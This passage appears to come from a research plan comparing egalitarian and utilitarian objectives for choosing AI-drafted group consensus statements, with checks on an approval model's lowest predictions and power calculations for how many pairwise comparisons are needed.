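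The main hypothesis is supported only if the egalitarian choice has the higher minimum approval and the utilitarian choice has the higher average. If the egalitarian choice is higher on both, it may just be a better statement overall. If it is lower on both, the approval model's lowest predictions are probably unreliable.

To check those predictions, the researcher can count how often the participant with the lowest predicted approval gives the lowest real rating. In a group of five, guessing would be right 20% of the time when there are no ties. To measure the size of the error, it is better to compare predicted and real ratings among people with low predicted approval than among people who gave low ratings. Even a well-calibrated model will seem too optimistic about people who gave low ratings, because they were selected by how their ratings turned out. The researcher should run both checks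 separately for people with unusual opinions or writing styles, as Tessler and colleagues warn that an approval model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English.

#### How many comparisons it takes

If $w$ is the true win rate, the number of untied comparisons needed is approximately

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w-0.5}\right)^2.$$

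The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 56% | 543 |
| 55% | 783 |

The lower rows are probably more realistic. When Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with trained human mediators, who could earn a generous bonus for each winning statement, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. If two objectives choose among the same model's drafts, participants' preference for one objective's choices over the other's could easily be weaker than that.

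The numbers in the table assume independent comparisons. A group's ratings on different questions are likely to be related, because the same difficult member may be present each time. With four usable comparisons per group and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of comparisons required rises by 30%, from 194 to about 250 and from 783 to about 1,020. The analysis should then compute intervals by resampling whole groups. The two-part hypothesis needs even more data, since two independent tests that each have an 80% chance of success will both succeed only 64% of the time.

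A larger sample also makes a null result more useful. If each objective wins half of 783 independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%, which excludes a win rate of 55% for either. With 194 comparisons, the interval runs from 43% to 57%, which doesn't exclude a difference as large as the one between the Habermas Machine and the human mediators.
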